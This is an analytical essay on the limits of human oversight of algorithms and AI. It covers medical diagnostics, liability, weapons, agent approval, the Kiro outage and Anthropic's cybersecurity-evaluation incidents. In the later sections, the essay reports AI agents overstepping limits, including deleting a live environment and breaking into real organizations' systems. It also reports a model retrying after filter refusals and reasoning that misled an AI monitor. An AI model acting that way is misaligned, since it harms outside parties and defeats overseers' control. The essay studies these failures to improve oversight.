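*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) covers 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" oversight without defining the word.

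Green argues that people cannot reliably perform any of these forms of oversight. Police officers in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule risk scores, but typically to detain defendants whose scores favoured release. They are also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explaining an algorithm's answer can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to check.

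Some of this evidence is less damning than it looks, since a judge who detains a defendant rated low-risk may be weighing something the score leaves out. Green also cites a study in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. But he identifies a problem, similar to Bainbridge's irony, that better training will not remove. Agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than the staff do, then ask the same staff to catch the algorithms' mistakes.

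His more serious charge is that the requirement makes bad systems acceptable. After Detroit police arrested a Black man on a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. A tool that is usually wrong can still produce useful leads, as tips from the public do, but only if officers treat its matches as leads, and the London evidence suggests that they often don't. The chief and the vendors had chosen to use the tool anyway, and could then blame the officers who were supposed to check it, much as airlines and manufacturers can blame a pilot in Elish's moral crumple zone.

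Guidance from European and British data protection authorities suggests treating an algorithm's decisions as solely automated if reviewers agree with it too often. The reviewers of a very accurate system would then have to overrule some of its correct answers to show that they were reviewing it.

Green wants institutions to do the overseeing. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to explain in writing why it suits the decision, and show by experiment that staff can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city council approval for surveillance technology. Green would let a trustworthy algorithm make most of the decisions that need little discretion, and would not use an untrustworthy one for decisions that need a lot. An elected council could still approve a bad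 tool, but an inquiry would then have to ask why the council approved it, as well as whether a detective checked one match.

Others have since replied that oversight can succeed if organizations meet certain conditions. Duke Health's *Comment* summarizes a commentary on medical AI that names four: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and a practical way to intervene. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that accountability gaps come from design choices, and they want staff to be able to verify that a system is working correctly.

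*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight among several people. A radiologist might correct a single report, while developers watch the error rate over thousands and a compliance officer can order retraining. The developers can easily see a slow decline in accuracy that would be nearly invisible in a single report. This division addresses a weakness in Article 14, which is written around individuals facing a screen.

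These proposals are closer to Green's position than they first appear, since he also accepts oversight that someone has shown to work. However, they are frameworks that describe what oversight needs, and they don't show that people oversee AI successfully when those needs are met.

### Doctors and a failing AI

Doctors ought to be good overseers of AI because they have years of training and the authority to disagree with it. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs.

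Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested how well people notice when a diagnostic AI malfunctions. They asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation, but it was right on only 90 percent of the first ten recordings, 60 percent of the next ten, 50 percent of the third ten and none of the last ten. During the last ten, the picture on the screen also came from a different recording than the sound, as an extra clue that the system was malfunctioning.

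The participants' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so the participants accepted 42 percent of its wrong answers. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly.

In the first block, the AI alone would have been right 90 percent of the time. The participants were right 81 percent of the time, so they must have overturned correct AI answers in at least 9 percent of cases, and in more if they also fixed some of its mistakes.

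Half the participants had to give their own answer about each sound before seeing the AI's. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, and Green had listed it as one of the more promising remedies. It did not help. In the last block this group scored 52 percent, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their unaided answers had stayed about as accurate as before, but their confidence in those answers fell faster than their trust in the faulty AI, and they gave up their own answers for the AI's.

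This was a laboratory task with no patient to examine, and real systems rarely fail so completely within forty cases. But the participants could replay each recording as often as they liked, which doctors in a busy clinic could not do. It is also hard to blame them for trusting a system that the researchers had described as 96 percent accurate. A hospital puts its doctors in the same position when it passes on a manufacturer's accuracy figure.

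Schlicker and colleagues suggest two standards for successful oversight. The doctor and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the doctor alone. The participants failed the first standard at the start, when the AI was good, and the second after the AI had deteriorated.

### When a reviewer makes things worse

Careful reviewers can add more errors than they remove. Suppose an AI handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer corrects 20 of the errors (40 percent) but also overturns 38 of the 950 right answers (4 percent), so the total number of errors rises from 50 to 68.

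The reviewer is ten times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. But right answers outnumber wrong ones by nineteen to one, so the review adds more errors than it removes. It would reduce errors only if the first ratio exceeded nineteen. The table shows some changes that would reverse this result.

| Situation | Errors before review | Corrected | Added | Errors after review |
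|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 50 | 20 | 38 | 68 |
| Reviewer overturns only 1% of right answers | 50 | 20 | about 10 | about 40 |
| Reviewer corrects 80% of errors | 50 | 40 | 38 | 48 |
| AI gets 200 cases wrong | 200 | 80 | 32 | 152 |
| Reviewer sees only 100 doubtful cases, which contain 30 of the errors | 50 | 12 | about 3 | about 41 |

At the original rates, review does more good than harm once the AI is wrong in more than about 9 percent of cases. This fits *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 106 experiments, which found that combining people with AI tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better.

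Counting all errors equally can also mislead. If the 20 errors the reviewer corrected were missed cancers and the 38 they added were unnecessary scans, most patients would want the reviewer. With these numbers, review does more good than harm if the benefit of correcting an error is more than 1.9 times the harm of adding one.

A hospital cannot do this calculation unless it knows its reviewers' rates. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) proposes planting known errors among the cases and counting how many the reviewers catch. The hospital would also need to plant correct answers and count how many the reviewers wrongly change. *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that the legal scholar Price wants regulators to test medical AI with minimal supervision by clinicians, and experts to audit random samples once it is in use. That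 is reasonable for a system that has proved to work better without clinicians, though someone still has to act on what the audits find.

### Who is liable when doctor and AI disagree

Under the basic rule of malpractice, doctors are liable for harm if their care falls below what a competent colleague would have provided, whether or not they use AI. A hospital or manufacturer may be liable too. It is less clear how jurors will apply the rule when an AI system detected something the doctor missed.

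Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked 1,334 adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, 73 percent sided with the patient if an AI had found the bleed, compared with 50 percent if the AI had missed it too and 56 percent if the radiologist had used no AI. In the lung cancer case, 79 percent sided with the patient if the AI had found the cancer and 64 percent if it had not. Telling people how often the AI raised false alarms made them more lenient toward the radiologist in the brain-bleed case.

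*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), an earlier experiment with similar results, found that doctors reduced their risk of liability by accepting an AI's advice to give standard treatment. Rejecting its advice to give unusual treatment gave them no similar protection.

Mock jurors read a short summary and do not deliberate, so the percentages do not predict verdicts. Even so, the risk of being sued gives radiologists a bad incentive. A radiologist who follows a false alarm orders an extra scan and rarely ends up in court, but one who overrules a correct alarm faces jurors who already know the outcome. It is legally safest for the radiologist to defer whenever the AI finds something, which defeats the purpose of having a radiologist check it.

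Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, argues that regulators who demand a task people cannot reliably perform are in effect requiring a breach of duty. That overstates the problem, because negligence law asks for reasonable care, and a reviewer can take reasonable care and still miss an error. Htin's stronger argument uses a formula from American courts, which requires a precaution if its burden is smaller than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. If a hospital buys an AI because it detects patterns doctors cannot see, doctors cannot verify those patterns by eye, however hard they try. Developers and hospitals can take less burdensome precautions, such as displaying the AI's uncertainty and training doctors on its failures, so Htin would place those duties on them.

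### Weapons

Military crews have far less time than radiologists to check a machine's judgment. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On March 23 a Patriot's software classified a returning British Tornado as an enemy missile that homes in on radar. The crew accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. British investigators found that the software's criteria for identifying such missiles were too broad and that the Tornado's friend-or-foe signal had probably failed. On April 2 Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software.

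On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but the crew, who were also fighting Iranian gunboats, reported a fighter descending toward them. The ship's large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so someone had to compare successive altitude readings during the battle. The Navy's investigation pointed to stress and the crew's expectation of an attack, and the US military disciplined nobody.

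The Patriot crew trusted its system too much, and the Vincennes crew trusted its system too little. A rule that a human must approve each launch would not have saved either aircraft, because both crews could have held fire and chose to shoot.

Campaigners and some governments therefore ask for meaningful human control, rather than just a human in the loop. By this they mean that people should keep real, informed control over the use of force. The British group Article 36 introduced the phrase in 2013. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for it. The system, including its operators, must respond to the facts and moral reasons that matter, such as the presence of civilians. It must also be possible to trace the outcome to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts responsibility for it. Longo (2026), in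 *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, similarly asks that people be able to understand, contest and answer for what a system does, from its design to the review afterwards.

Governments have not agreed on a definition. The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which gives commanders more discretion. Even the philosophers' definition has a practical limit. The captain of the Vincennes had the authority to hold fire, and his ship had the correct data. He was plainly answerable for the decision, so the philosophers' second condition was arguably met, but 290 people died because the first condition was not met.

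AI makes the problem of time worse because, as Longo notes, it can greatly shorten the time between collecting data and acting on it, often with little human oversight. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026. That averages more than one target every 90 seconds, but many people work in parallel, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target.

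One strike in that war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, The Next Web, June 2026).

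These accounts could all be true. If the target file was out of date, the software could have worked as designed, and a person could have approved the strike with nothing on the screen to suggest that the target was a school. If someone ignored a warning, that person had a real chance to prevent the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, so outsiders could not tell who had seen a warning or what the person who approved the strike could have checked.

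## AI agents, the people who approve their actions and the companies that build them

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task through a series of actions, with little or no step-by-step instruction. If a user asks it to fix a faulty program, it may read files, run tests, install software and change settings on a live server. While a doctor checking a diagnostic AI judges one answer at a time, someone overseeing an agent has to follow a stream of steps, in which a harmful step can look much like the harmless ones around it.

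### What approving an agent involves

Many agents ask for permission before they act. The user sees a command, often with a sentence explaining why the agent needs it, and clicks to allow or refuse it. Approving 300 steps in an afternoon at 30 seconds each takes two and a half hours. The user often cannot tell what a command will do, because that depends on other systems and on the agent's next steps. The explanation may not help, since a language model can write a plausible reason for a bad action as easily as for a good one.

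Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, argued in June 2026 that people who repeatedly approve an AI agent's actions get worse at it. *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance* (Lyons, 2026) quotes him as saying that they will do a good job, then an okay job, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them to hospital staff who run to every alarm on their first day, learn that most alarms are false, and eventually miss a real one. He would keep human approval for the few places that absolutely need it.

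Brandwine offered no measurements, and Amazon sells agents, which are worth more to customers if they need less supervision. But his claim fits decades of research on automation complacency. Someone who has approved 500 harmless requests is also right to think that the next one is almost certainly harmless.

His alternative is "accountability end to end". According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, Amazon gives each agent its own identity, so a log reads "this agent did this on behalf of Eric". If the agent causes an outage, the person who deployed it is responsible. Fixed limits also block some destructive actions.

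In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) make a philosophical case for a similar shift. They imagine an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. If she approves every reply, she gains little by having the agent, and if she only reviews overall patterns, she may discover a breach of confidence too late. They propose that she write rules in advance, including when the agent must stop and ask, then inspect the logs and revise the rules. She would have to answer for what the agent did even if she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions.

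This gives the overseer a job that a person can do. But rules written in advance are least reliable in situations nobody foresaw, as Perrow complained about the rules for nuclear operators. The approach also assumes that the person who deploys the agent is free to decide how, or whether, to use it.

### The Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, Amazon's cloud-computing division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had an interruption in mainland China to Cost Explorer, a service that lets customers track their spending. The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026) in the Financial Times. Four people familiar with the matter said engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

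Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorization by default and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. It also said that AI's involvement was a coincidence and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. Employees said that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them, and that nobody had required a second person's approval, which such changes normally need.

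Employees also described an earlier outage involving another Amazon AI tool. Amazon called the claim that it had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the outage had happened elsewhere in the company.

The two accounts of the December outage are mostly compatible. The excessive permissions were a latent condition in Reason's sense. They explain why the deletion was possible, but not why it happened. A human engineer with the same permissions could also have deleted the environment, but most engineers would hesitate before deleting a live service to fix it. In June, Brandwine described agents that become fixed on this kind of solution. An agent asked to upgrade a database may settle on deleting and recreating it, and if told that it lacks permission, it may look for another way to do it. He was not discussing the December outage, but his description makes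 it hard to accept that the AI's involvement was a "coincidence".

Last Week in AWS, a newsletter by the cloud-cost consultant Corey Quinn, paraphrased Amazon as saying that the AI did what it was told and the human should not have told it to. Amazon's remedy put less blame on the engineer than its press statement did. The company introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which makes sense only if the old arrangement relied too much on one person. Management had also encouraged that reliance. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that Amazon wanted 80 percent of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was tracking them closely. If whoever deploys an agent is responsible for it, the managers who set that target share responsibility for Kiro.

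Amazon gave the same explanation in March 2026, after several outages on its shopping site. It said that only one had involved AI, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The company still called the cause "unrelated to AI" and described it as a user error that its systems had allowed to spread too far. According to Fortune (2026), internal documents had first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and CNBC reported that someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss the incidents.

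### When the agent's choices are part of the cause

Amazon attributes the accident to the person and treats the agent's behavior as mattering little. Anthropic first gave a similar account of its own incidents in the summer of 2026, then withdrew it.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) described tests in which a Claude model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests. In three incidents, models got into the systems of real organizations. Anthropic judged this "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that people had set up the tests badly and the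 models had, arguably reasonably, mistaken real systems for simulated ones.

In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January. It still called the configuration error the proximate cause, but it now described the models' behavior as a second failure, saying they had interpreted the evidence in ways that favored continuing and had pursued the task recklessly.

The models behaved differently under the same kind of misconfiguration. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, assumed that the company was part of the exercise and continued. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems ran, while repeatedly writing in its reasoning that everything was simulated. An internal research model stopped when it realized that its target was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. The Next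 Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the incidents as a supply-chain problem, since one firm had built all the tests. That problem explains how the models reached the internet, but not why one stopped and another continued.

Anthropic also restarted its models from points in the middle of the incidents, changed the evidence and watched what they did, which nobody can do with a pilot. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorized, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 carried on when the evidence of a real target became clearer, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. The research model's good behavior turned out to be partly luck, because it kept attacking in most reruns.

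Older accident theory rarely needed such experiments. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve jammed and people made the decisions. On the 737 MAX, MCAS followed a fixed rule that an engineer could read. Nobody wrote a rule telling Mythos 5 to publish that software. The model selected that step from many possible ones, so an investigator has to explain why it did so as well as why the safeguard failed.

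Reason's Swiss cheese model also fits agents less well, because an agent can keep trying until it finds the holes in the defences. Anthropic calculated that a filter it uses in its coding product would have refused 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions. In a limited number of reruns, the model often tried something similar after a refusal, though the filter usually blocked that too.

An agent's written reasoning can mislead whoever checks it. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, itself an AI model, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was fake, but about half when that reasoning was removed. A person approving those actions one at a time would have seen the same persuasive text.

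None of this shifts the blame to the agent, because its tendencies come from training, which the company controls. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. It released the version without them, partly because employees found that version much more usable and partly because the company suspected that the exercises made the model lazy. Anthropic now calls leaving them out a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behavior. The omission created a latent condition in the model, in addition to the one in the test.

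### Whom people blame

Observers seem inclined to blame the person who worked with the AI. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four online experiments with about 1,800 people in total. Participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake with loan applications, such as discriminating against some applicants. One member was always human, and the other was either a second human or an AI system. Nothing in the story indicated which of them was at fault. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a scale of 0 to 100, with higher numbers assigning more to the first human. In some versions, participants imagined being the first human.

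| Experiment | Person judged | Share with an AI partner | Share with a human partner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302 people) | Oneself | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| 2 (602 people), serious harm | Another employee | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
| 2, minor harm | Another employee | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| 3 (296 people) | Oneself | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
| 4 (601 people) | Another employee | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
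| 4 | Oneself | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

(For serious harm in the second experiment, the paper also gives a figure of 65.6, but 64.6 fits its other results.)

The human's share was 7 to 13 points higher alongside an AI, whether the harm was serious or minor. In the second experiment, the belief that the AI had less autonomy than a person statistically accounted for slightly less than half of the effect. The researchers did not preregister their plans, and reading about an imaginary bank is very different from facing a disciplinary hearing.

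The participants may not have been wrong. If a machine cannot bear moral responsibility at all, the human's share on this scale should arguably be 100. The more serious distortion comes from the scale, which did not let participants assign responsibility to the bank that set up the team or the company that sold it the AI. Press coverage and disciplinary hearings often leave out the same parties.

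Overseers may feel less responsible when an AI leaves them only one option. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and an AI left six, four, two or one of them available. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. People left with one option felt less responsible than the others, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. The single-option group also made the most accurate decisions in the earlier emergencies, because the AI always left the correct action available.

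Participants could reject every option but rarely did. Someone who approves an agent's commands is in much the same position, because they see one proposal and refusing it leaves the problem unsolved. Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that an approver could feel little responsibility before an accident and that others could assign them a large share of it afterwards, although the tasks were too different to show this directly.

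Companies can also protect themselves by wrongly treating the machine as the responsible party. In a Canadian case decided in 2024, a chatbot on Air Canada's website had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and made the airline pay. Amazon, which sells Kiro, had the opposite incentive and insisted that its agent's autonomy had nothing to do with the outage. Companies may therefore describe their software as more or less autonomous depending on whose complaint they are answering.

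### Can an AI company be a high reliability organization?

If responsibility extends to developers, it matters whether they can operate such systems safely. Perrow thought good management could not remove the danger from complex, tightly coupled technology. In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, began to study organizations that seemed to prove him wrong. They observed air traffic control, a nuclear power plant and US Navy aircraft carriers, all of which ran hazardous operations with very few serious accidents. Researchers call these high reliability organizations.

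On the carriers, the researchers found crews that switched between central control and local discretion, which Perrow had thought no organization could combine well. Crews followed rank in routine work, but when the pace rose, whoever knew most about a problem made the decisions, and even a junior sailor who saw a hazard could stop a landing. Karl Weick, an organizational psychologist who worked with the group, and his colleague Kathleen Sutcliffe later described the habits behind this, including treating small failures as warnings and distrusting simple explanations.

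Scott Sagan tested both theories on the US nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He expected the record to favor the optimists, because there had been no accidental nuclear war, but he found a series of close calls in the archives. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the wrong signal, and pilots headed for their nuclear-armed interceptors believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

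Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better. He also found that military units had played down or hidden failures to protect themselves, which undermines the learning that high reliability depends on. La Porte replied that his group had described how some organizations succeed and had never promised that others could copy them. The evidence does not fully settle the matter. An optimist can point out that an officer with a car stopped the aircraft, though it would be rash to rely on that happening again.

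For an AI company, Perrow's view implies cutting connections so that a failure cannot spread, and giving up systems for which this is impossible. Anthropic's incidents support the first part, because the company believes that they would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. High reliability research implies that the company should search for small failures and let any employee stop a test. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and later scanned about 481 million transcripts, but it started only after OpenAI's July 21 disclosure that its models had escaped a test environment. Anthropic did not find the January incident until August, whereas an aircraft carrier crew learns of a mistake within seconds.

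Carriers also have years of practice with stable technology, while AI companies replace their models every few months. Kroll and colleagues see the preconditions for disaster throughout the technology industry, including relentless rush work and cultures of "no bad news". They recommend senior posts for safety staff and rewards for habitual skeptics. These measures would help, but they would not give a company time to learn how one model fails before training the next.

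### Just culture and reporting

An organization cannot learn from small failures that its staff conceal. In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had nearly made the same mistake, but the warning had not reached TWA. In 1976 US aviation authorities set up a confidential reporting system, run by NASA because pilots might not trust their own regulator. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident.

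Just culture extends this bargain to discipline within an organization. In a version that safety consultant David Marx popularized in 2001, managers console someone who made an honest slip, coach someone who drifted into a risky habit, and punish someone who consciously ignored a serious risk. A common check is to ask whether a similarly trained colleague would have done the same in that situation. The AWS employee who called the outages foreseeable said engineers had let an agent work without intervention at least twice, which suggests that a colleague might well have done the same.

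Dekker has pointed out that much depends on who draws the line between a slip and recklessness. Managers usually draw it, and their own decisions may be part of the cause. The software industry has a related practice, the blameless postmortem, which reviews a failure without looking for culprits. Anthropic invoked it in July and said it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its alone. That was better than blaming its contractor, but a company that excuses everyone also excuses its executives. Protection from punishment makes sense for an engineer who may otherwise stay silent, but much less for a firm that profits from the risk and controls the records.

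Public investigators can demand evidence from airlines. Anthropic invited METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, to investigate its incidents with wide access to transcripts and staff. The initial agreement ran for eight weeks and could be extended only if both sides agreed, so METR's access depended on the consent of the company it was investigating.

Some governments have started to require AI companies to report serious incidents. Under the EU's AI Act, makers of high-risk systems must report them to national authorities, normally within 15 days and sooner after a death. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report them to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, gave large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also protected certain employees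 who report catastrophic risks.

The California definition is narrow. It covers loss of control over a model that results in injury or death, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's four incidents probably fall outside it, since nobody is known to have been hurt and the company found no attempt at concealment. The affected organizations could not have reported the incidents themselves, as neither of the two that Anthropic first contacted had noticed the intrusion. A rule modeled on aviation would also cover such near misses, and would protect employees who report them without protecting the company from what the reports reveal.
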